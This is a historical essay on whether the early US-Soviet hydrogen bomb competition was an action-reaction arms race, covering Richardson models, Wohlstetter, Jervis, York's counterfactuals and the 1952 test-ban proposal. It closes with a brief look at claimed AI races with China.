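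Governments take time to react to each other. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds this delay to the Richardson model and calculates the critical delays at which a steady balance can turn into repeating cycles of buildup and relaxation.

American yields do not fit the basic model. In the model, if two countries start with no arms and the constants stay the same, neither country's arms ever fall. Yet the total yield of the American stockpile fell by almost half in 1961, while the Soviet Union was still building. The equations could instead be applied to spending, which Richardson was writing about, or to the number of weapons, which kept rising in the United States until 1967, but then they would not explain why yields grew or why they stopped growing.

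### Arms races and war in the statistics

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. He added up the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913 and plotted each year's increase against the total. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line, as the model requires, but there were only four of them.

Later researchers asked whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He checked how fast both sides' military spending had been growing before each dispute. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

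Much of this startling difference comes from how Wallace counted. He treated each pair of enemies in a world war as a separate case, so two wars supplied most of his examples. In 1983, Paul Diehl merged such cases and used a different measure of military buildup. He found that only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual buildup ended in war, and that ten of the thirteen wars had no such buildup before them.

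Later studies fall somewhere in between. Susan Sample, who compared the two methods and added more cases, found that mutual buildups made war more likely before 1945 but not afterwards. Because countries already in a dispute are an unusual group, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) studied long-standing rivals instead. They found that arms races raised the risk of both disputes and war. However, they studied conventional arms, and some of the correlation must arise because rivals that expect a war are the most likely to arm for it.

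These results are of limited use for understanding the hydrogen bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union are a single pair of countries that never fought each other directly, so they add almost nothing to a sample of wars. The studies also do not explain what drives arms races.

Researchers have also tried to measure whether American and Soviet military budgets responded to each other, with mixed results, in large part because the Soviet figures are poor. Moscow's published budget was nearly useless, so the CIA estimated what Soviet forces would cost at American prices and wages. A pay raise for American soldiers therefore increased estimated Soviet spending. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defense, although Soviet forces had not changed. Even if American budgets followed these estimates, they may not have been responding to Soviet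 behavior.

### McNamara's speech

Robert McNamara made "action-reaction" a familiar phrase in 1967, when the United States was deciding whether to build defenses against ballistic missiles. At a summit that June, he lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on why such defenses were dangerous (National Security Archive, 2021). On September 18 he made the case to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco.

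According to the summary in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, McNamara argued that a heavy American missile defense would only lead the Soviets to build enough missiles to overcome it. Both sides would have spent a great deal, and neither would be safer. He said that even the realistic possibility of a weapon was enough to set off a reaction. He also spoke of a "mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons, in which pressure comes from all directions to build any system that works.

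McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, described his own decisions. When he took office in 1961, he knew the Soviets could build many missiles but not how many they would build. He therefore bought enough to be safe against a large Soviet force, and the Soviets built far fewer than they could have. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information. He did not promise to plan differently in future, and he told his audience that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case." If both governments follow that rule, each will always build somewhat more than the other's actual forces justify.

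McNamara ended the speech by announcing a smaller missile defense, officially against China. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) calls the speech "deeply conflicted." Domestic politics explains much of the conflict, since President Johnson faced heavy pressure in Congress to build some kind of missile defense. A critic in The New York Review of Books described both the missile defense and McNamara's acceptance of the supposed "missile gap" in 1961 as "the victory of politics over reason." On that view, domestic politics explains McNamara's decisions better than the action-reaction theory he popularized.

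### Wohlstetter's objection

In two 1974 articles for *Foreign Policy*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the idea that fear of exaggerated threats drove the arms race. If it had, he reasoned, American forecasts of Soviet forces should have been too high. He compared the forecasts that secretaries of defense had given Congress from 1962 onward with what the Soviets had deployed by the forecast dates.

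The forecasts were mostly too low. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, reported on 51 of them. Each gave a range. The middle of the range exceeded the real figure only twice, and the top reached it only nine times. For intercontinental missiles, the middle forecast averaged two-thirds of the number the Soviets built. The error was larger for growth, since the Soviets added about three times as many new missiles as the forecasters expected.

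Wohlstetter also criticized the reasoning behind the action-reaction theory, arguing that a large enemy program need not produce a large response. McNamara, for example, rejected a heavy missile defense because he expected the Soviets to overwhelm it. A country may also build weapons because it expects its rival to do nothing. If "reaction" covers all these cases, Wohlstetter wrote, then action-reaction is "simply a portentous tautology."

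In the second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, Wohlstetter (1974) asked whether there had been a race at all. Adjusted for inflation, American spending on strategic forces had fallen from more than $19 billion in its peak years, between 1956 and 1961, to under $7 billion in 1974. The total yield of American strategic weapons in 1972 was back at about its 1955 level. Between 1958–60 and 1972 the number of offensive strategic warheads rose by about half, but their average yield fell to less than a quarter of what it had been. Even after allowing for small bombs' more efficient use of energy, he calculated that the area these weapons could destroy had halved since 1960.

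These figures seriously weaken the idea of an endless spiral, but Wohlstetter's evidence begins after the events most relevant here. His forecasts start in 1962, when yields had already peaked, and cover missiles and bombers rather than megatons. His spending series starts in 1956, near the peak. By the Energy Department's figures, the yield of the American stockpile grew about 240-fold in the four years to 1957. A rise like that followed by a fall is evidence against Richardson's runaway case, but it doesn't show that the two countries were never racing.

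Wohlstetter did have one example from the early 1950s, and it undermines the assumption that fear always led to more of the same. Some scientists who doubted the value of the hydrogen bomb recommended a huge North American air defense system instead. Wohlstetter traced their advice to low estimates of what fusion weapons and long-range rockets would do for the Soviet Union. These underestimates helped justify billions of dollars in new programs.

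Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, describes the best-known reply from defenders of the arms race idea, which his grandfather, the former Defense Department official Paul C. Warnke, published in 1975. The elder Warnke did not dispute the numbers. He compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill, each copying the other and neither getting anywhere, and cited the American missile defenses and multiple warheads that had followed Soviet work on missile defense. He thought it did not matter whether the pace was rising or falling, because neither side could use an advantage.

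On the other side, Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "misleads as much as it informs," although he thought each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programs. Gray wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that has long favored strong nuclear forces. National Institute for Public Policy (2021) accepts that the two countries' programs interacted, but finds no case in which the United States was "the lead cause of an action-reaction arms race." That conclusion is hard to apply to the hydrogen bomb, because the United States tested one first, with 26 times the yield of the Soviet test in 1953.

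### The Pentagon's own history

In the summer of 1974, as Wohlstetter's first article appeared, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered a secret history of the strategic arms competition from 1945 to 1972. He wanted a comprehensive account because none existed, according to the preface of a supporting study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975). The historian Ernest May and the defense policy specialists John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe finished the main volume, *History of the Strategic Arms Competition*, in 1981. The government later released much of it.

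May, Steinbruner and Wolfe, who had access to classified files from many parts of the U.S. government, found that the two countries watched each other and adjusted, but neither simply matched the other weapon for weapon. Budgets, rivalries between the armed services and the habits of each government also shaped what each country built and when. Their research therefore supported neither McNamara's simple version of the theory nor its opposite. They had no access to Soviet files, so their account of Soviet motives is much weaker than their account of American ones.

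A study like this is more useful than a correlation between budgets, because it can draw on memoranda in which officials cited an enemy weapon as a reason for a decision. Such memoranda are not hard to find for the hydrogen bomb, but an official could cite an enemy weapon to support something he already wanted.

### When both sides are afraid

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that fear can drive an arms race even if nobody is aggressive or foolish. He called this problem the security dilemma, a term John Herz had introduced in 1950. The dilemma is that much of what a country does to protect itself makes other countries less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*).

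Jervis used Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to explain how people who want the same thing may still end up with less. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. When a rabbit runs past, each hunter would still prefer a share of the stag, but one who thinks that someone else will chase the rabbit had better chase it first. Countries are worse off than hunters, because no government can promise what its successors will do, and arms bought for defense can usually serve for attack.

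The dilemma is worse for a country that would suffer more from being cheated. A country that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. Jervis took the hydrogen bomb debate of 1949 as an example. Opponents of a crash program thought the American margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not be fatal, and supporters thought it was not. On this reading, the two groups could have disagreed even if they had the same view of Soviet intentions.

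The spiral model is the security dilemma repeated over time. Each country arms from fear, but its rival sees the arms and not the fear, so the rival becomes more suspicious and arms in turn. The remedy would be reassurance. But if the rival wants to expand, reassurance is dangerous, because the rival will treat it as weakness and ask for more. Jervis had discussed both cases in a 1976 book, and he stressed that the same behavior fits either one, since a country building bombs may be frightened or ambitious. Governments can't tell which from its behavior, so they have trouble recognizing a security dilemma and getting out of it.

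After the Soviet archives opened, Jervis (2001) returned to the question in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* He found that Stalin had been almost impossible to reassure and that a calm world would not have suited him, because he needed foreign enemies to justify his rule. Later Soviet leaders did not want war, but they expected communism to spread and felt a duty to help it. American leaders would gladly have kept things as they were, but they believed the Soviets would not, so they often went on the offensive. Jervis wrote that "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains." He concluded that the Cold War as a whole was fundamentally a clash of social systems.

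Jervis was more willing to see a security dilemma in the arms competition, at least after the mid-1960s, when both sides could be sure of retaliating. He argued that from then on "nightmares of inferiority" drove both governments, and neither sought superiority to bully the other. He made no such claim about the early 1950s. American fear in those years is easy to document, but he found Soviet fear of the West hard to measure because the documents are often vague about it.

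The security dilemma explains why a frightened government would want a hydrogen bomb, and want it first, but it explains much less well why that government would need a bomb of a particular size. To protect itself against cheating, the United States needed bombs that would reach their targets and do unacceptable damage, and a bomb of 60 or 10,000 megatons was not noticeably better for this than one of 10.

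### Laboratories, services and Congress

Many of the people who knew the weapons laboratories best attributed the escalation to causes within the United States. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, wrote in *Race to Oblivion* (1970) that American decisions had set the pace for most steps in the arms race, often before the Soviets had done anything comparable. He blamed a "technological exuberance" that swept aside other considerations, rather than wickedness on anyone's part. Weapons scientists enjoyed their work and believed in it, and they could usually find someone in the armed forces or Congress who wanted the result.

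Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, made a similar argument in 1980. In his experience, new warheads began when someone in a laboratory saw a possible improvement. The military reason came afterwards, and the officers who presented the requirement had often picked it up from the scientists. This was not always so, since Bradbury complained in 1958 that the military now dictated sizes and yields to Los Alamos. But Teller described Gnomon and Sundial to the GAC with no known request for either, which closely fits Zuckerman's pattern, as does the Air Force's later study of 1,000-megaton weapons.

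Ken Young and Warner Schilling argue in *Super Bomb* (2019) that organizations mattered more than scientific curiosity. They used interviews Schilling conducted in the 1950s with more than sixty people involved in the hydrogen bomb decision. The AEC, Los Alamos, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House all had different interests in the weapon. Young and Schilling think the quarrel over the bomb was in many ways a substitute for one about whether the United States should rely on SAC to destroy Soviet cities. That helps explain why the bomb's opponents, after losing in 1950, turned so quickly to battlefield weapons and air defense, which competed for the same money and uranium.

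Pressure also came from Congress, where Brien McMahon and William Borden of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy treated delay as close to disloyalty. Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb partly to head off a public fight.

York's career shows the limit of this explanation. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1988* (1988), he recalled thinking he was finished with weapons for good after 1945, until the first Soviet atomic test brought him back. In an earlier interview from the same series, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1986* (1986), he called Livermore "one of the consequences of the Korean War." The laboratory, which later competed hard for work, existed because of events outside the United States, but once established it kept producing ideas whether or not anything further happened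 in the Soviet Union.

Wohlstetter also objected that while some people in every government compete for bigger weapons budgets, others compete to cut them, and he saw no reason why the first group should always win. He was right about yields, since SAC never got its 60-megaton bomb. Livermore, which had proposed the largest bombs anyone had thought of, soon made its reputation with one of the smallest hydrogen warheads. Competition between laboratories pushed designers toward very large or very small weapons, depending on what customers would pay for.

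### Soviet weapons or American forecasts?

The timing of the tests counts against the view that Soviet hydrogen bombs pushed American yields upward. The United States tested Mike before the Soviet Union tested Joe-4, and even King, an American fission bomb, was more powerful than Joe-4. The United States therefore did not need larger bombs to match the Soviet test.

The Joint Chiefs used the Soviet test to argue for more hydrogen bombs, predicting that the Soviets would be ahead by 1958 unless American production sped up. Their forecast of Soviet strength was probably much too high. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1958 at under a thousand weapons, fewer than the United States had owned in 1953. The United States did speed up production, so the prediction can't be tested directly, but a slower American program would hardly have given the Soviets more bombs.

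Other important decisions were also based on forecasts of Soviet progress. The Soviet test of 1949 came as a shock partly because, as York remembered, many officials had forgotten or never heard the scientists' estimates of when it would come. The Soviets had tested a fission bomb, but the Americans responded with a hydrogen bomb program because they expected the Soviets to build that weapon too. Foster's 1952 plea for more hydrogen bombs also assumed that the Soviets might have caught up, when they were about three years behind in staging.

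Forecasters sometimes underestimated Soviet weapons and sometimes overestimated them. Los Alamos had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1952, three years later than it came. In the late 1950s, forecasters expected far too many Soviet intercontinental missiles. McNamara, in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, recalled the conflicting Air Force and CIA estimates behind that "missile gap." Wohlstetter pointed out that the same forecasters underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe by roughly the same number. Forecasters knew very little and were not simply inventing threats to please their employers, but officials who wanted a weapon could choose the estimate that helped them.

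Even the forecasts of Soviet weapons do little to explain the largest bombs. Teller described his two devices eleven months after Joe-4 and two months after the Castle tests, in which two hydrogen bombs yielded more than twice what their designers had predicted. Nothing in the released record links his devices to an expected Soviet weapon of similar size.

SAC made a 60-megaton bomb a priority in 1957, a year after the Soviet Union built RDS-202. The timing suggests a reaction, but SAC did not know about the Soviet bomb. Both programs arose because the two countries had learned how to build staged weapons and each had powerful people who wanted to enlarge the design. RDS-202 may still have been a response to Bravo, whose effects had been in the newspapers for two years, but nobody has published a document that shows this.

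The Tsar Bomba is the strongest evidence that fear of the Soviet Union drove the escalation. Eisenhower's government had repeatedly turned down proposals for very large bombs. Khrushchev's announcement and the test that followed led American officials to begin the studies that ended with McNamara's request of 1963.

In responding, American officials were also partly trying to find out whether the Soviets had a use for such a bomb that Americans had missed. The Soviet designers, by their own account, had started from speculation in the foreign press. If their memories are accurate, each side took up the idea because it suspected that the other knew something it didn't.

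The action-reaction theory fits all of this if "reaction" includes responses to forecasts, rumors and newspaper stories. McNamara accepted this broad definition when he said that a potential weapon was enough to cause a reaction. But under that definition almost no decision could count against the theory, because someone in Washington was always expecting some Soviet advance. If a reaction must be a response to a weapon the other side has tested, the best American examples are the order of January 1950, which followed a fission test and specified no yield, and the studies of 1961 to 1963, which produced no bomb. Every large increase in the yield of American tests came between that order and those studies.

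## Would American restraint have been safe?

Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all predicted disaster if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb and the United States did not. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, tested that prediction in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), soon after the government released nearly all of the GAC's 1949 report in 1974. He imagined that Truman had taken the committee's advice, then worked out, date by date, where each country would have stood.

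York mainly asked whether the United States could have safely held back even if the Soviets went ahead. The committee had also hoped that the Soviets would hold back and that bombs of unlimited size would never exist, but American restraint could have been safe without achieving either. In York's best case, such bombs would have been invented late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, to agree to do without them. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought the benefit would have been worth a small risk.

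### York's alternative worlds

York imagined two histories in which the United States gives up the Super in 1950 and the Soviet Union ignores the example. In both, the Americans follow the rest of the committee's advice and work harder on fission bombs and the booster. Joe-4 explodes in August 1953, as it really did. Its debris shows that fusion took place, and Washington starts a crash program with broader support than the real one had in 1950. If that program had taken as long as the real one, the Americans would have exploded their equivalent of Mike in April 1956, though York thought they would probably have been faster.

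| Event | Actual world | "Most probable" alternative | "Worst plausible" alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb (King) | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| First American multimegaton test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Joe-4 | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First Soviet staged test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

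The two alternatives differ only in the last row. In the worse one, the American test comes between two months before the Soviet test and five months after it. York thought that gap would not have mattered, because a country usually needs several years after a successful test to build a large number of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. Even if the Soviets had tested first, he thought, American fission bombs would have kept the country safe. He called the common belief that following the committee's advice would have led to disaster "almost surely wrong." Scientific American went further and called the committee's opposition "basically correct" in the article's subtitle.

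### What the United States would have had instead

King would have been available in either alternative world. Bethe first proposed it as a substitute for the Super, and it became a backup only because the Super went ahead. The Americans might have tested it sooner, because the date of the 1952 test series depended on the much more complicated Mike device.

By the two-thirds rule, a 500-kiloton bomb destroys a little under half the area that the first Soviet staged bomb could, and about a tenth of what Bravo could. It would still have destroyed the center of any Soviet city. York expected the United States to need it in only a few cases, and relied mainly on the large stock of ordinary fission bombs. The country had 1,169 nuclear weapons in 1953, and almost none of them were hydrogen bombs.

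The weak point in this argument is surprise attack. A stockpile deters an enemy only if enough of it survives, and a megaton bomb could miss an airfield by miles and still wreck the aircraft on it. A few Soviet hydrogen bombs in 1956 could not have destroyed every American bomber base at home and overseas, but several years of unanswered production might have given the Soviet Union enough to do so. York's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the United States could have caught up.

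York had good reasons to expect a fast program. When the Americans were planning Mike, electronic computers such as MANIAC and UNIVAC were unfinished or very new. A year or so later they were in full use, and a program that began in August 1953 would have had them from the start. He also assumed that theoretical work on the Super would have continued at its old pace after 1950, but that pace was very slow.

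Computers also only partly explain the earlier delay. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews (*The H-Bomb*, 1990) that physicists could have ruled out the Classical Super earlier, because the data for the calculations already existed. Richard Garwin thought the key measurements could have been made earlier too. Nobody had made them a priority. If Truman had rejected the Super, the Americans might have gone on believing in the wrong design until 1953.

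The new program would also have needed to find the right design. In his secret 1952 history, Bethe wrote that staging "came about by a series of accidents." One was the choice of mechanism for George, a 1951 test in which a large fission bomb ignited a small amount of fusion fuel. York acknowledged that George was a response to the first Soviet atomic bomb and became central to the Super program. In his alternative worlds, nobody would have had much reason to hold that test.

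But the Soviets found staging without a George test, probably by working on the Sloika's poor compression. This suggests that a capable laboratory would have found the idea one way or another, which supports York's American timetable. It also makes his "most probable" world less likely, because in that world Soviet designers take years longer than they actually did. If staging was instead a lucky accident, the Soviet delay is easier to believe, but the Americans might not have found it on time.

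York does not discuss the fuel supply. The AEC built its first lithium-6 plant for the hydrogen program, and needed more than two and a half years after approving it to collect enough fuel. If the AEC had started on the plant only after Joe-4, the same schedule would have delivered the fuel in the spring of 1956. The first test could have used liquid deuterium, as Mike did, but deliverable bombs would have had to wait. The Soviets already had lithium deuteride in 1953. The Americans actually had hydrogen bombs for emergency use more than a year before the first Soviet staged test. In York's worse alternative, they would probably have had none until months after it. That gap is more serious than York allowed for, but still short compared with the time the Soviets would have needed to build a large force.

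He also left out how Americans would have reacted. In October 1957, when the United States owned more than 5,000 nuclear weapons, the small Soviet satellite Sputnik caused a national panic. A Soviet multimegaton explosion two years earlier, after an American president had publicly renounced the same weapon, would probably have caused a worse one. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance even though the United States had tested first. If the Soviets had tested first, Congress might well have paid for a larger buildup than the one that took place.

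### What Mike may have given away

York expected American restraint to delay the Soviets because he thought the Mike test had helped them. Its ten-megaton explosion showed them that a much better design existed than the one they would test in 1953. He added that careful analysis of the fallout "may well have provided them with useful information" about the better design.

Hirsch and Mathews developed the point about fallout in an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reissued in December 2025. Heavy atoms in the compressed fuel of a staged bomb absorb far more neutrons than they otherwise would. Chemists found two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that good scientists could have inferred the compression, which he called the "key to the whole business," from such evidence. He also thought the Soviets would have needed about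 three years to use the information, which was the time between Mike and the first Soviet staged test.

As another example, he said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had learned about compression from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them. Bethe thought the British had needed a similar amount of time to build their bomb, but they tested staged bombs in 1957, two years after the Soviet test. He said of the Soviet case, "I can't prove it."

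Hirsch and Mathews say they do not know whether the Soviets used the debris, but consider it "beyond dispute" that the information was available to them. But only a country that could collect the dust and analyze it well could have obtained that information. The Americans had been doing this since 1948, while the Soviet designers have said that their country could not yet do it properly in November 1952. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered boxes of fresh snow after the American test, hoping to find traces of it, and that a chemist absentmindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

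A Soviet physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article in May 1991, in an issue for Sakharov's seventieth birthday, and its editors hoped that weapons scientists would respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov responded publicly five years later in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). Yulii Khariton had been the scientific head of Arzamas-16 from 1946 to 1992, so he was in a position to know, but he also had reason to defend his laboratory's originality.

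Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The earliest known Soviet note on staging dates from January 1954, fourteen months after Mike. If the debris had revealed strong compression, it is hard to see why the designers would have kept trying to enlarge the single-stage Sloika until 1955. Wellerstein and Geist add a political argument. Sakharov became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, and the security services could have damaged his reputation by taking credit for his bomb, but they have never done so. Bethe himself credited Sakharov's ideas for both Soviet bombs in *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), which appeared some months after Hirsch and Mathews's article.

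It is harder to rule out that the American test encouraged the Soviets to look for a better design, since they could have learned that it was very large without analyzing any fallout. But they had planned from early on to make the Sloika a megaton weapon, and their trouble with it would have led them to look for better compression anyway. York's "worst plausible" world therefore seems at least as likely as the one he called most probable. His conclusion that restraint would have been safe mostly holds, because he meant it to cover the worse case.

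### Would Stalin have held back?

Soviet interest in a superbomb began well before Truman's decision. According to Goncharov, intelligence about the American work reached Moscow in 1945. That October the London *Times* reported a physicist's claim that bombs a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb were now possible. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet atomic project, sent a physicist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about it. Bohr, who had advised Los Alamos during the war, replied that a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal." His answer did not satisfy the project's leaders, and in December Yakov Zel'dovich reported to them on the possibilities of fusion. By June 1946 a group under him was studying it, but the leaders kept the effort small because the fission bomb had priority.

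The large Soviet program began on February 26, 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, when the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. The timing suggests that the announcement mattered, and without it Stalin might have left the work at a lower priority for a while. But the designers already had the ideas for the Sloika and its fuel by 1949, and the successful atomic test that August had freed people and money for the next weapon.

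Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria understood what the hydrogen bomb could do and that nothing could have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have taken American restraint as a trick, or as stupidity or weakness, and in either case would have gone ahead to exploit it. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1950 with no access to Stalin's thinking, so this is an informed guess, but he had little reason to flatter the advocates of the American bomb.

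The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet program, said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that after Hiroshima, Stalin wanted to build a bomb as quickly as possible and keep the Americans from gaining any diplomatic advantage from theirs. In his account, Stalin thought that looking frightened would invite more pressure, and accused his foreign minister, Molotov, of being too soft on the West. In 1946 Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten "people with weak nerves." He did not expect a war for another twenty or thirty years, but he wanted the Soviet Union to have the newest weapons when it came.

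Holloway was at first closer to Bohr's view that the Allies might have avoided an arms race by telling Stalin about the bomb before they used it, but he gave this view up while writing his book. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway and would probably have taken a frank statement about the American bomb as a threat, although he still thinks Truman should have made one. Holloway was discussing the fission bomb, but Stalin had even more reason to want the hydrogen bomb, because in 1950 the Americans had several hundred fission bombs and the Soviets had only a few.

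Stalin died in March 1953, however, and York's best case depended on the men who followed him. In March 1954 Malenkov said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. His colleagues objected, and he took it back the next month. Soviet leaders could evidently disagree about nuclear weapons by then, which would have been unthinkable two years earlier, but the men who objected to Malenkov's warning won. The Soviet Union also already had a fusion bomb, and its weapons program had produced its first note on staging two months before Malenkov's speech.

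### The test ban proposed in 1952

Restraint did not have to rest on trust. Fermi and Rabi pointed out in 1949 that if a country broke a pledge not to develop the weapon, others could probably detect its test. In 1952, when the Americans were much closer to a working bomb, a panel of consultants proposed a narrower agreement that would ban only tests.

In April 1952 Acheson appointed five consultants on disarmament, including Oppenheimer as chairman, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, and Allen Dulles, then deputy director of the CIA. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), they met on May 6 with officials who had spent months on proposals for the United Nations. These proposals involved stages of disclosure and inspection that nobody expected Moscow to accept. Dulles suggested that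 each side open a single factory to neutral inspectors, as a test of good faith. Bush made the simpler suggestion that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The Americans would find out whether the Soviets kept their word without having to inspect Soviet territory.

Checking such a promise would have been unusually easy. The GAC had pointed out in 1949 that nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb without exploding one. A government could hide a laboratory or a factory but not a test like Mike, because an explosion of several megatons in the atmosphere shakes the ground, sends a pressure wave around the world and spreads radioactive dust that aircraft can collect far outside the country's borders. The Americans had already detected the Soviet tests of 1949 and 1951.

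The promise would have needed a clear limit. American scientists had used small amounts of fusion fuel in two tests in 1951, and both countries would have wanted to keep improving boosted fission bombs. A ban on all tests involving fusion would have ruled out such tests, while a ban on "hydrogen bombs" would have led to arguments over whether Joe-4 was one. A limit on yield, such as one megaton, would have been easier to apply. If their designers' account is right, the Soviets would have been less able than the Americans to analyze debris, but they could have learned of a large test from the American press. Within weeks of Mike, newspapers printed letters home from sailors who had seen it.

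The panel recommended postponing the Mike test, which was due on November 1, three days before a presidential election. Bush told Acheson it was wrong to leave the next president with a more dangerous world that he had no part in choosing. In a written report early in September, the panel argued that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that the bomb was possible and push them to work harder, and that the debris might give them information. Hydrogen bombs on both sides would hurt the West more, since it had more large cities, and they would let the Soviets get more destruction out of their limited uranium and plutonium. The Americans had enough fission bombs to risk a delay.

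Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, made the main case against a test ban. He expected the Soviets to use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and then break it with a test. He doubted that the United States could always detect violations from outside, and he thought an American lead might frighten Moscow into an agreement. He was wrong on the last point, since no agreement followed Mike and the Soviets went on to test Joe-4. His worry about cheating was more serious, but it applied less in 1952 than in 1949 because the Americans now had a design and had nearly finished the device. They could have kept it ready and exploded it within months of a Soviet violation, while continuing to build the lithium plant. But Mike might have failed, and the Americans would then have found out too late.

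The proposal had almost no supporters in Washington. Many opponents of the hydrogen bomb had left the government or changed their minds. Under American policy, the fighting in Korea had to stop before any disarmament agreement could take effect. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, dismissed the idea, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the panel's request, but he let it be known that he would not mind a technical delay until after the election, and the AEC sent Eugene Zuckert to Enewetak to look for one. The weather forecast favored the original date, and the test went ahead.

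Bush still regretted the test in 1954, when Oppenheimer's accusers were holding the panel's advice against him. An agreement not to test would have been "self-policing," he testified, because a violation would have been known at once. He called going ahead a "grave error" and said that those who had pushed the test through had "a great deal to answer for." Nobody had asked the Soviets, so Bush can't be proved wrong. Judging by Sakharov's and Holloway's accounts of Stalin, the Soviet leader would most likely have refused, or accepted and kept his designers working. But an offer would have delayed the United States by only a few months, and the next president would have learned something useful from a refusal.

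### Would bombs have stayed small?

In both of York's alternative worlds, each country has multimegaton bombs by 1958 at the latest. American restraint alone would therefore have delayed the rise in yields by about three years. Yields might then have risen faster, because a government that felt it had lost time would have been less willing to listen to people like Thomas Murray or Eisenhower's budget officials.

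A ban on tests could have done much more. Livermore could offer the Air Force an untested 60-megaton bomb in 1958 because by then American designers had exploded many staged weapons. Without the Mike and Castle tests, nobody could have been sure that staging worked, and a general would have been foolish to depend on it. The largest proven weapons would have been King, at 500 kilotons, and perhaps Joe-4. The Soviets might have built their 1.8-megaton Sloika without testing it, but they could not have raised that design's yield much further.

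The difference would have been large, but not large enough for the countries fighting a war to survive it. In 1957 the American stockpile held 5,543 weapons with a combined yield of about 17,500 megatons. If every one had been as powerful as King, they would have totaled about 2,800 megatons and could have destroyed roughly a third as much area. The United States could not have built that many King-sized bombs, because each needed a great deal of enriched uranium. But a few hundred could still have destroyed every major Soviet city.

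The clearest gain from restraint would have been avoiding harm from the tests themselves. If the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1952 to stop at a megaton and kept to it, the Bravo test would not have happened, and the people of Rongelap and the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* would have escaped its fallout. If the United States had held back alone, it would probably have tested a similar bomb in the Pacific a few years later.

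## What does this history teach about races in other dangerous technologies?

Most people who cite the nuclear arms race as a lesson today are thinking about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them want their own country to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most mental work, or superintelligence, which would far outdo them. Their case closely resembles the one Strauss made in 1949. They argue that the rival, now China, will build it regardless, and that coming second would be a disaster. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that if America paused for safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.," and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that in military AI "speed wins."

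Other writers see the nuclear record as a reason to distrust that argument. Some doubt the race is real, and others think running a real race would be more dangerous than losing it.

### Mistaken races

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two "mistaken sprints." In the late 1950s, American experts rushed to build intercontinental missiles because they thought the Soviets were ahead. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, compared with about forty American ones. The scientists who pressed for the first atomic bomb feared a German one, but in June 1942 Hitler had decided against a crash program. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to go ahead given what they knew. They want governments to spend more on finding out what rivals are doing,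 and they warn that this is hard with AI because a country can easily fake progress in software.

The hydrogen bomb fits their pattern only partly. The Soviets were already working on fusion weapons when Truman made his decision, so an adviser who told him that the race was imaginary would have misled him. The advocates of the Super were right about what the Soviets would do. Later officials were wrong about how far along the Soviets were, and York thought the advocates had also been wrong about what would happen if the Soviets got there first. An assessment of a claimed race therefore has to cover what the rival will do, how far along it is, and what would happen if it got there first.

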